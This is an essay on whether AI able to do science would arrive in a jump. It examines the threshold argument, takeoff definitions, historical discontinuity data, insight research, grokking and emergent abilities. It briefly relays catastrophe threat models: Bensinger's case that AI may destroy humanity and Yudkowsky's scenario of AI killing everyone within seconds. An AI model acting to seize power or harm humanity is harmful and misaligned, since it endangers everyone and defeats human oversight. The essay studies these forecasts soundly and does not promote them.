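# Would AI that can do science arrive in a jump? The threshold argument examined

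## The argument and where it comes from

Artificial intelligence already does parts of scientific work, and forecasters disagree about how it will come to do the rest. Some expect AI systems to take over research piece by piece, along trends that anyone can follow from year to year. Others expect the systems to become powerful in a jump, and the threshold argument is a case for this view. A threshold is a level of some underlying quantity at which a small further increase makes a large difference to what a system can do. According to the argument, AI systems will probably cross many thresholds on the way to doing science. Whether progress is gradual or comes in a jump affects how much warning governments, companies and researchers would have.

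In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the range of intellectual work that people do. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. The mathematician Irving John Good wrote in 1965 that this might end in an "intelligence explosion". STEM-level AGI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics) is a narrower and more recent term for AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people do.

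### The exchange of June 2022

For years the best-known argument for a sudden takeoff relied on recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky made it central to his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. By 2022 some critics thought this focus showed that MIRI had reasoned badly about AGI, since AI was advancing quickly without any system rewriting itself.

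Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger answered for MIRI in June 2022, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* They wrote that around 2008 most people who discussed AGI thought it could not rise far above human ability, or that economic growth would carry on as usual if it did. They described recursive self-improvement as a cautious reply to those people, because a machine that can do AI research need not stop near the human level. In their account, the reply never depended on a "seed AI", a small and well-understood program that takes over the work of improving itself, although Yudkowsky had once thought such a program was a likely route. They did concede one large change of mind, that people might fumble their way to an AGI that can do drastic things before it does much to improve itself. One reader disputed this history, pointing out that MIRI's predecessor, the Singularity Institute,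 had intended to build a seed AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had debated Yudkowsky on the speed of takeoff, replied under the post that it missed the main disagreement. He argued that improving AI is one of many things people do, so AI should surpass them at it at roughly the same time as at other tasks. He expected wide variation around that rule, and gave a range he admitted to making up: AI would surpass people at between 15 and 60 per cent of tasks before it surpassed them at AI research and development. He expected machines to take over some parts of a research project while people still added value in others, so progress would speed up over years. The improvements would look like ordinary AI research, and firms could share them as they do now.

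Christiano contrasted this with the view he attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky, in which a single innovation might carry an AI past a critical point, k > 1, where k is the average number of further discoveries that one discovery makes possible. In his own view, AI development passes that point well before takeoff, without any dramatic change. Forecasters could then estimate the speed of takeoff from how fast AI improves while people still do most of the research.

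Christiano thought a gradual takeoff could still be fast, and he gave a reasonable probability to one that would count as fast when measured by the pace of economic growth. He thought it very unlikely that a takeoff would happen over weeks or that a small team would bring one about alone, and he offered predictions for the following five years to make the difference testable.

Soares answered that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He argued from evolution that natural selection, by fairly mundane means, pushed humans past thresholds that chimpanzees did not cross. Some other process, neither natural selection nor minds redesigning themselves, then drove many further gains. Soares expected more such shocks. Self-improvement would make a shock larger, and his median guess was that it would play some part, but his forecast would stand even if the first AGI were too messy to be worth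 rewriting. He also granted that he and Yudkowsky had probably conflated the self-improvement threshold with other critical thresholds in the past, which had caused some of the confusion. The important threshold was whichever came first, and it might well be one that nobody had foreseen, since there seemed to him to be many.

Christiano did not see why it should look that way. He asked whether Soares had an existing phenomenon in machine learning in mind, whether there was a general argument for thresholds that would survive if the one about k failed, or whether everything depended on the step from chimpanzees to humans. One reply was to ask whether things would still look smooth once a large organisation could work out how to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. A longer reply listed the reasons that make up the threshold argument.

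### The six premises

Put into numbered form, with the wording tidied, the list runs as follows.

1. **Scientific understanding often comes suddenly.** Science has "click" moments, in which many pieces of a problem fall into place at once.
2. **Starting a field or a technology is a 0-to-1 change.** It creates something that did not exist before, and it is therefore more threshold-like than the improvement of existing fields and technologies tends to be. This includes fields that nobody has yet thought of, which an AI might open simply because it thinks differently from people.
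3. **Discoveries lead to more discoveries.** Recursive self-improvement is the obvious example, but a new branch of science can also set off a chain of findings, and further new branches, without any AI altering itself.
4. **One set of mental machinery serves all the sciences.** People did not evolve separate faculties for biotechnology, astrophysics, materials science, economics and topology. Whatever they had was enough for all of them, although none of these fields existed while the human brain was evolving. An AI that can do one science should likewise have the machinery for the rest.
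5. **The human sciences appeared almost together.** They sprang up within a few decades or centuries, and AGI would probably open all of them at once in much the same way.
6. **An AI would therefore reach many thresholds at about the same time.** Their combined effect could be enormous even if no single one of them would have mattered so much alone.

Sudden understanding and 0-to-1 change are separate reasons to expect thresholds, and either could hold without the other. A new technology might begin at a definite moment after years of trial and error, without any flash of insight, and a flash of insight might only improve an old technology. The premise about chains of discovery concerns how much lies beyond a threshold. On this premise, the first discovery there gives access to others.

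None of this yet implies a jump in AI's overall power. Even with thousands of thresholds, each with its chain of consequences, the world could change at a steady pace if AI crossed them one by one over several decades. Premises 4 and 5 are meant to rule this out. If the same machinery does astrophysics and biochemistry, the development that makes one possible makes the other possible too, and the speed with which people opened the sciences serves as evidence that this has happened once before. Premise 6 draws the conclusion from these premises. It depends on the common machinery to bring the thresholds close together, and on at least one of the earlier premises to establish that there are significant thresholds to cross.

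Premise 4 includes the qualification that some technique might in principle produce an AI that matches people across astrophysics but not biochemistry. On this view, such a technique would be very strange, and developers would have to aim for it on purpose, because general methods are a much easier way to build an AI scientist.

The conclusion is about probability, and nearly all the wording is comparative: 0-to-1 changes are *more* threshold-like than incremental ones, chains of discovery *increase* the effect, and the bunching of thresholds *raises* the chance that their total impact is extreme. The list contains no claim that every discovery comes suddenly or that a jump is certain. One gradual invention therefore doesn't refute the argument, though a long run of them would lower the probability of a jump.

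### Bensinger's version of 2023

Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, stated the view more fully the following spring in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (April 2023). The piece mainly argues that AI may well destroy humanity, and the claim about science is its first step. He uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution never selected them for either. Abilities that evolved to solve other problems happened to open up all the sciences at once. He argues that having all the sciences together is worth much more than the sum of their separate values, because progress in one helps with others and because one new insight can lead to dozens that depended on it. His argument includes the common machinery and the chains of discovery from the 2022 list, but not the clicks.

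The 2023 essay also gives reasons why AI would not stay at the human level for long after reaching it. Bensinger thinks people are far below the ceiling on scientific ability. They can hold very little in working memory and can barely multiply two longish numbers in their heads, whereas a machine might in principle consider thousands of mathematical structures at once. Engineers can work directly on an AI's scientific ability, whereas evolution never selected directly for ours. More computing power makes software more capable, and developers currently use far more of it to find a good system than to run one. His example of the result is the board game Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest in about a year. He reasons that any one of these advantages might take AI past people, so AI would stay at the human level for long only if all of them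 failed to do so.

Bensinger chose the term "STEM-level" because some definitions of AGI might already have covered GPT-4, which OpenAI had released the month before, and he meant something stronger. A month later, his *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023) defined STEM-level AGI as AGI whose basic mental machinery is enough for "par-human reasoning" in every hard science. This definition doesn't require knowledge, so a STEM-level AGI could fail at physics because it had never learned any. Bensinger wrote the essay after the philosopher David Chalmers asked for the case for AI catastrophe as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. He supplied one for the sake of discussion, but warned that people's actual reason for expecting disaster is "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence" rather than a crisp deduction.

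Readers were unsure whether "par-human" referred to one person or to humanity as a whole, and if to one person, which. Bensinger replied beneath *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* that the system must be at least as productive as a scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a hard science that deals with the physical world. Its work need not merit a Nobel prize, but it has to be "fully doing science", which includes designing and running experiments and handling physical tools. He was unsure which human scientists it should have to match, and tentatively suggested the top 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in these subjects. He also suggested a rougher test, which was whether the system would eventually build a superintelligence if given enough time, data and equipment. He thought GPT-4 fell short because it lacked some of the machinery that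 leading scientists use, though he based this only on an overall impression of its output.

With the term defined, the disagreement with Christiano is narrower than the words "gradual" and "jump" suggest. Both men accept that an invention starts working at a particular time. They disagree about whether AGI has yet to be invented, or whether developers already have the basic thing and need only keep improving it. The point had come up before the 2022 thread, when Christiano, Ngo and colleagues talked about the first aeroplane in a group discussion after Christiano's debate with Yudkowsky. Christiano held that somebody had to make the Wright Flyer much better before it became important, and that aviation grew into something more like an industry along the way.

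Bensinger saw less disagreement about what would happen after AI reaches human scientific ability. As he understood Christiano's scenarios, they also left little time between an AI that matches human scientists and one that far exceeds them. In 2023, he took Christiano to be betting that the gradual progress would come earlier, over a couple of decades or more between GPT-4 and an AI that could do science as well as people.

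## What counts as a discontinuity

Two forecasters could agree on every event of the next decade and still disagree about whether AI had arrived in a jump. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far above its earlier trend, so anyone who predicts one has to say which quantity and which trend. In the debate about AI, four claims often run together:

- Inputs will jump, because developers suddenly put far more computing power, data or research effort into AI.
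- Ability will jump for given inputs, so that a small addition to steadily growing inputs makes AI far more capable.
- Ability will jump over calendar time, whatever the reason.
- AI's effects on the world will jump, for instance in economic output or military power.

Each of these can happen without the others. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was about ten times the size of the largest earlier language model, yet its errors in predicting text fell roughly as far as the known relation between size and error implied. This was a jump in inputs but not in ability for given inputs. A new training method could instead make AI much better with no extra computing power. If AI took over AI research, ability might rise sharply within months simply because research effort had. And a very capable system might spend a year inside a laboratory before it changed anything outside.

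The threshold argument mainly concerns ability for given inputs, whereas recursive self-improvement on its own supports only a jump over calendar time.

### Approximate continuity

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) base a safety plan on what they call approximate continuity. They assume that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to those inputs. They do not assume that progress will be smooth in calendar time.

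The difference matters most if AI becomes as good as human experts at machine-learning research. Shah and colleagues see a significant chance that this would cause a large jump over time. But they count research done by AI as research effort, so the inputs would surge too. AI could therefore go from assisting chemists to far outperforming them within a few weeks without violating the assumption, which rules out only a drastic acceleration relative to the inputs.

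The assumption lets a developer test safety methods on present systems and prepare for the abilities that the next few increases in scale might bring, without having to guard against AI of unlimited power. This doesn't require perfect foresight. Shah and colleagues accept sudden improvements on three conditions:

1. They are not too large. A model does not go in one jump from being completely unable to do a task to doing it reliably.
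2. They are not too frequent. Surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with them at reasonable expense.
3. They are not too general. The improvement affects a narrow ability, and the model's weaknesses elsewhere limit what it can do with it.

A sudden insight in one branch of chemistry could satisfy all three. The threshold argument conflicts most directly with the condition on generality, because it predicts that many abilities will arrive at about the same time.

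### Takeoff by the clock and by the economy

Definitions of takeoff vary in the same way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano proposed an economic measure in 2018. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, he counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it ever doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one.

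Even a slow takeoff in this sense would require extraordinary growth. An economy growing by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. Christiano expected such a doubling because a worse version of AGI would be easier to build, so it would come first and have almost as large an effect.

A calculation in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how little warning a slow takeoff can give under Christiano's definition. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as all humans to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI was producing only about 1 per cent as much as humans. If human output stayed level, world output would grow by roughly 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent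 in successive years. World output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, and AI's output stays on trend throughout.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff might on average take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because weaker AI can speed up AI development along the way. Whether growth looks continuous also depends on the period studied. World output over the past 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, which makes it continuous in that sense, but on the scale of millennia the Industrial Revolution seems to come from nowhere. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses this example and calls such curves "continuous, but fast".

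Yudkowsky objected that Christiano's measure leaves out the future he thinks most likely, in which growth stays near 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. World output would then never double in either one year or four, so the definition could not classify this future. Less extreme cases are also a problem. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's abilities improve from how fast its impact grows, and Sarma and colleagues note that the two could diverge if abilities rose quickly inside laboratories before any deployment. *AGI is not a milestone* takes the distinction furthest, arguing that no level of ability has special significance and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. Someone could accept the claim about impact and still expect a jump in AI's abilities.

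### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures the size of historical jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. It divides the improvement by the previous yearly progress, then subtracts the years since the last record.

Suppose the fastest machine of some kind ran at 120 km/h four years ago, and the record had been rising by 3 km/h a year. A new machine now runs at 192 km/h. The 72 km/h gain equals 24 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only four years have passed, so the machine arrived 20 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It calls a jump robust if, in the researchers' judgment, it clearly departs from the past trend. A large jump may not be robust if the data are noisy or the series is short.

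The size of a discontinuity depends heavily on the curve researchers use to extend past progress. The steamship Great Eastern reached its size about 400 years early if they assume linear or exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years early if they assume the accelerating curve that warships of the period seem to have followed.

The measure also makes discontinuities hard to achieve in a field that is already moving fast. Sarma and colleagues cite a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human professional. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Ten years at that rate is about 17 doublings, or a factor of more than 100,000. To produce even a moderate discontinuity, an AI that could manage one-hour tasks would have to jump to tasks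 of some 140,000 hours, about 70 years of full-time work. A commentator on AI Impacts' method made a similar point about spending. If a secret project had spent a trillion dollars when the leading AI projects spent about 100 million, it would have been just under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. AI could therefore bring enormous surprises that AI Impacts would not call discontinuities.

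### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts looked for technologies that might have progressed abruptly, rather than picking them at random. Its researchers drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from outsiders, for which they had offered a bounty. They then chose measures of progress that they could find data on, which gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of the 38 trends it examined, and 39 of these were jumps of a century or more. Most occurred in trends too unclear to support a firm judgment. Ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, produced large, robust jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one large, robust jump. Grace warned that much of the data was somewhat unreliable, but said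 she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten events.

The 32 per cent figure is at best a loose upper bound on how often technological trends in general contain such a jump, because the researchers looked where they expected to find jumps. A fair sample would include many dull trends that nobody would think to nominate. However, the researchers studied some trends only for limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

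Whether large jumps are rare also depends on how one counts. A trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in an average year, but such jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* called the base rate for all technologies "extremely low" and found no convincing argument that AI would exceed it, but treated the question as open.

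Two patterns in the data bear on AI. First, jumps were most common in product features that are useful but not the main goal, such as the size of ships. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The six trends that tracked how well products did their main job had only two jumps in total, neither of them large. General ability is close to the main thing AI developers want, so this pattern favours smooth progress, although six trends is a small sample. Second, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace thought this needed checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a sign of faster progress to come.

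Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had contributed suggestions to AI Impacts, tried to remove the selection problem. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not chosen them for their jumps. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the technologies. He assumed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' test for large and robust jumps, and so put the chance that a given technology has such a jump in its lifetime at roughly 10 per cent. For a technology that does jump, he estimated the chance of the jump coming in any given year at about 1 per cent.

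One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high. The two investigations had eight technologies in common. Sempere had listed seven of these as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three. That is more than a third, which by itself would raise the estimate. However, some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies, and a broad category will probably contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare. The rate for a single technology could therefore be much lower.

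Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to settle the fraction. He also divided his list into broad and narrow technologies and found big discontinuities in 24 per cent of each group, which gives the objection little support. The researcher thought AI might be one of the broad categories, in which case the higher rate would apply. But many jumps within a broad field hardly matter for safety, such as the researcher's example of a sudden improvement in cancer diagnosis. Sempere's own figure for AI was about 30 per cent, at perhaps 2 per cent a year, though he said he had not reached it in a principled way.

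Another critic thought the exercise nearly useless for judging risk, because historians who dig far enough can make almost any development look continuous. A few specialists may watch a number rise for years without knowing what it will lead to. The critic asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. This objection does not make the measurements wrong, but it explains why a smooth trend in ability is poor evidence that the effects will be smooth for people who were not following it.

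Shah and colleagues think threshold effects are the most compelling reason to expect a future jump. For example, AI might reach a level of coherence in reasoning that opens up many new abilities at once. They still expect little from such effects, because other technologies also have thresholds and have rarely jumped. This comparison is fair only if AI's thresholds are spread out like those of other technologies. Soares and Bensinger deny that they are, because they expect one set of machinery to carry AI past many thresholds together.

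### A smooth cause with an abrupt effect

Suppose a research project has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and nobody can repair a failure, the project succeeds with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Chance that 50 steps all succeed | Number of steps an AI can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 95% | 8% | about 14 |
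| 98% | 36% | about 34 |
| 99% | 61% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 |

Raising the success rate of each step from 95 to 99 per cent turns a project that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Whether this is a discontinuity depends on the definition.

Suppose each generation of AI uses ten times the computing power of the last and makes half as many errors per step, starting from 10 per cent. The chance of completing the project rises from 0.5 per cent to 8, 28, 53, 73 and 86 per cent. No generation adds more than about 25 points, so AI never goes from incapable to reliable in one jump, and DeepMind's condition on size holds. The condition would fail if a single generation cut errors from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Better measurement doesn't remove the problem, because laboratories want completed projects and, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, the uneven measure is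 often the one people care about.

Whether the condition on generality is met depends on how much projects differ in length. If most sciences need projects of about 50 steps, they will all come within reach over the same few generations of AI. If the lengths vary widely, the sciences will come within reach at different times. At 90 per cent reliability per step, a ten-step project already succeeds about a third of the time, while at 99 per cent a 500-step project still succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time.

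The pace in calendar time depends on the interval between generations. With one generation a year, success rises from 8 to 53 per cent in two years, which is fast but follows from the trend in errors. If automated research cut the interval to a month, there would be a jump when progress is measured against time, but not when it is measured against inputs.

AI Impacts' method gives conflicting answers depending on how progress is measured. Suppose that a generation arrives each year and that the one before the series began made errors on 20 per cent of steps. Its chance of success was about 0.001 per cent, so the next generation added half a percentage point. The one after that adds about seven points, or 14 years of progress at the previous rate. Against a linear trend, this is a moderate discontinuity of 13 years, though two data points are too few for it to count as robust. Against an exponential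 trend, progress has slowed, because the chance of success rose about 360-fold in the first year and only 15-fold in the second. If progress is measured by the number of steps an AI can complete half the time, there is no jump, since that number roughly doubles with every generation. Grace found a real case of the same kind in the first non-stop transatlantic flight. Aircraft had improved gradually for years before their range let them compete with ships.

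Under Christiano's definition, whether AI arrives in a jump depends on how much an unreliable AI is worth. If people can easily check a finished project, as they can with some computer programs, an AI that succeeds 8 per cent of the time needs about 13 attempts per success on average, and it may be worth using long before it becomes reliable. If each failure destroys an expensive experiment, the same AI may be worth almost nothing until its errors are very rare, so its economic effect would come later and more suddenly. Christiano's expectation that weaker AI will transform the economy first is most likely to hold for work that people can check, or can repair when a step fails.

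## Sudden understanding in people and in machine learning

An AI can suddenly become able to complete a long project even though its reliability rises smoothly. The first premise of the threshold argument is the stronger claim that understanding itself often comes suddenly. This could happen in a system during training as well as in a person.

A student who has struggled with a type of proof for weeks may feel the method become clear within a second. Her marks on such proofs may jump from 20 to 90 per cent, or stay the same if the method is wrong. Even if it is right, it may not help anyone else for years. The feeling, the gain in performance and the gain in usefulness therefore need separate evidence. A forecast about AI depends on performance and usefulness, but most laboratory evidence about people concerns the feeling.

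### Insight in the laboratory

In the 1980s the psychologist Janet Metcalfe asked people to rate, every ten seconds, how close they felt to solving a puzzle. For 78 per cent of the puzzles they solved, this "warmth" rating rose by no more than one point on a ten-point scale before they found the answer. Before a wrong answer, the rating tended to climb gradually.

That experiment did not compare insight puzzles with ordinary problems, so Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) ran two that did, reported in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*. The first had usable ratings from 19 volunteers, who worked on classic insight puzzles and on problems that people solve in several steps. The second had usable ratings from 39 students, who worked on insight puzzles and school algebra. Every 15 seconds, participants marked a point on a three-centimetre line from cold to hot. Warmth rose more steadily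 on the multistep and algebra problems than on the insight puzzles. The difference was moderate, with an average correlation of 0.35 in the algebra experiment. This means that, leaving ties aside, an algebra problem showed a steeper rise than an insight puzzle in roughly two out of three comparisons.

Students also ranked unsolved problems by how likely they thought they were to solve them. Their rankings predicted success fairly well for algebra (a correlation of 0.40) but hardly at all for insight puzzles (0.08). However, Metcalfe and Wiebe had no independent test of which puzzles needed insight. They took puzzles that earlier writers had called insight problems, dropped some that people had described as a grind, and then proposed defining insight by the sudden rise in warmth.

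Later results are mixed. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) found that feelings of warmth rose more abruptly when people reported an "Aha!" experience. But in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving* (2016), 51 people tried to explain magic tricks, and their feelings of warmth did not differ between solutions with and without insight.

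The feeling is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is correct. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) found that answers accompanied by insight were more often correct, and that a stronger feeling predicted greater accuracy. They counted at least six studies with the same basic result. Yet Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, cite Metcalfe's earlier finding that people often felt very close to a solution just before they gave a plausible wrong answer. In the magic-trick experiment, people were more likely to repeat a wrong solution later if it had come to them as an insight.

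Performance can even improve before the feeling of insight arrives. *Unconscious Insights* describes an experiment in which second-graders discovered a shortcut for sums such as 18 + 5 − 5, which need no calculation. Judging by the speed of their answers, almost 90 per cent used the shortcut before they could report it, and within five more trials 80 per cent were aware of it.

### Darwin's notebooks

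A scientific discovery can take years, whereas laboratory puzzles take minutes and have known answers. Charles Darwin's discovery of natural selection is unusually well documented. In the autobiography he wrote as an old man, Darwin recalled that in October 1838 he read Thomas Malthus on population "for amusement", and that "it at once struck me" how favourable variations would survive and form new species.

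The psychologist Howard Gruber compared this memory with the notebooks Darwin kept at the time. In a 1981 essay, reprinted in Gruber and Bödeker's *Creativity, Psychology and the History of Science* (2005), he accepts that Darwin first saw the theory clearly on 28 September 1838. But Darwin had "had or almost had" the same idea several times in the preceding fifteen months. After writing it down, he went back to other subjects, and about two months passed before it began to dominate his thinking. A 1979 article in *The New York Review of Books* summed up the work of Gruber and other historians as evidence of "a creeping conviction" rather than a sudden triumph. Darwin had also met Malthus's central claim in a review of another author before he read Malthus's book.

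Much of the theory also came later. *Darwin's Other Books* (Eldredge, 2005) traces its development through his manuscripts. Darwin drew an evolutionary tree in the notebook he began in 1837, while he still thought that new species might appear suddenly. He reduced natural selection to three principles in 1839 and first called it that in a sketch of 1842. *That Darwin's Theory Was Essentially Complete* (Kampourakis, 2024) calls the eureka moment a myth and dates a radical change in Darwin's thinking to 1856, when he introduced a principle to explain why species diverge. He published the *Origin of Species* in 1859.

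Slow preparation is compatible with a threshold, since a gradual rise can lead up to one. The slow aftermath is a bigger problem for the threshold argument, because crossing the supposed threshold changed little for months and had no public effect for two decades. Someone who expects a jump could reply that an AI might do the remaining twenty years of work in a few weeks. That may be true, but it is a claim about how fast machines work, and it would hold even if understanding came gradually.

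Gruber also questioned whether insights are rare. The psychologist Herbert Crovitz logged two or three of his own a week for ten years. Gruber judged that Darwin had as many as one a day worth recording, or 300 to 500 a year. At such rates, insights are part of a scientist's steady progress, and a single one seldom transforms the work as a whole. Darwin's case shows that a scientist's own memory of a flash of insight is weak evidence that one occurred, but it is a single case with exceptional records, so it can't show how often great discoveries are gradual.

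### Grokking

One candidate for the machine-learning threshold that Christiano asked about is grokking, in which a neural network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered it in small networks that learned tables of arithmetic. One task was division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, so that 9 + 5 makes 2.

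1. The researchers split the table into entries for training and hidden entries for testing.
2. The network soon gives the right answer for every training entry but does no better than chance on the hidden ones. It has memorised answers without learning the rule.
3. The researchers keep training on the same entries. For a long time the test score barely moves.
4. The test score then climbs from chance to almost 100 per cent.

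In the most extreme example, the network memorised its training entries in fewer than 1,000 steps but took nearly a million to get the hidden ones right. It needed more training when it had fewer entries to learn from.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned modular addition and found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotating round a circle. They then measured how far this mechanism had developed at earlier stages of training. It had grown gradually, but the test score had stayed poor because memorised answers still interfered with the mechanism. Training also included a constant pressure to keep the network's internal numbers, or weights, small. This pressure eventually removed the memorised answers, and the test score jumped. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the jump as the moment when structure inside the network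 becomes usable by the part that produces answers.

An observer tracking these measurements would have had warning of the jump, but only if they knew what to look for. Nanda's team designed the measurements after finding the mechanism in the fully trained network. Nobody could do the same for an ability that no network has yet acquired.

Grokking also depends on how researchers set up the training. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes it to the size of the network's weights. A network with large weights can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new examples, while a network with weights in a middle range does well on both. If training starts with large weights and shrinks them slowly, the network fits the data early and generalises late. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it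 in arithmetic. The choice of plot also matters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that a plot of right and wrong answers often looks striking when a plot of the network's loss, a finer measure of its error, does not.

A network can also improve suddenly without memorising its training examples. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) studies networks that see fresh examples throughout training, so they have no fixed set to memorise. They still improve abruptly after a plateau. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks see each example once and at first do badly on both old and new examples. They gradually build internal "quiet" features, which initially barely improve their score, and then suddenly master the whole task.

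### Emergent abilities and the dispute over scoring

Grokking happens within one training run. Emergent abilities are jumps between models of different sizes, where an ability seems absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to them in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on their work to define an emergent ability as one where models perform at random until they reach a certain scale, and then do far better than random. Multi-step reasoning was one example. Extrapolating from small models would have missed the ability, since they gave no sign of it.

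Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of score. Many tests give a point only if the whole answer is right, so the score can shoot up while a model's reliability on each part of the answer rises smoothly, as with the 50-step project. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to scores that give partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth, predictable curves. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes a related result, in which a capability that combines several smoothly improving skills looks emergent because their success rates multiply.

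*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score rises continuously. The answer depends on whether one cares about predicting the jump or about its effects. A finer score that rises smoothly can help forecasters predict the jump, which weakens the claim that emergence is unpredictable. But the effects can still be sudden, because people often care about the all-or-nothing result. Scientific work is only partly all-or-nothing, since one false step invalidates a proof but a failed experiment can still rule something out.

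### Jumps that survive a finer score

All-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain sudden gains, because some remain when researchers use a continuous score. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly with different random seeds, which set the random starting point of a run. On some tasks the results formed two clusters, one of models that learned the skill and one of models that failed, with few in between. Depending on the seed, performance could rise smoothly or jump as model size increased. The clusters also appeared with continuous measures of error.

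Suppose that 20 per cent of runs at one size learn a skill, 50 per cent at the next size and 80 per cent at the one after. The average over many runs rises steadily, although each model either has the skill or lacks it. A developer who trains one model at each size might see a leap at any of them. Zhao and colleagues found that the two clusters, of successful and failed runs, can form at a size well below the one at which most runs succeed, so a few early successes may show that a skill is within reach. A developer would have to train many small models to find them.

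*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looked for the same thing within training runs. It used ten versions each of five Pythia language models, which come with copies saved at many stages of training. Skills appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned which earlier words to attend to for a given task. The largest model has 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It is not known whether chance matters as much in the largest models today, since few developers could afford to train one ten times.

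Plateaus and jumps also occur in reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models on mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem, a checker marks the result, and training reinforces whatever led to success. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model made almost no progress on a family of programming puzzles for a long time, then improved abruptly. The same pattern appeared when the model wrote simulations of bouncing balls, and when a different 14-billion-parameter model worked on another set of puzzles. The score was the share of attempts that passed every test, so some of the abruptness could come from the scoring method.

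But in reinforcement learning the score is also what the model learns from. All-or-nothing marking can therefore cause a real plateau, which no choice of measure afterwards would remove. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen when a model trains on short and long problems together:

- It masters the short problems first. On longer ones it earns almost no reward, and the few rewards it does get come mostly from lucky guesses, which teach it nothing useful.
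- Practice on the short problems continues to sharpen its internal features, even after its score on them has stopped rising.
- Eventually these features are good enough for it to solve some longer problems properly. The rewards become informative, and it quickly goes on to near-perfect accuracy.

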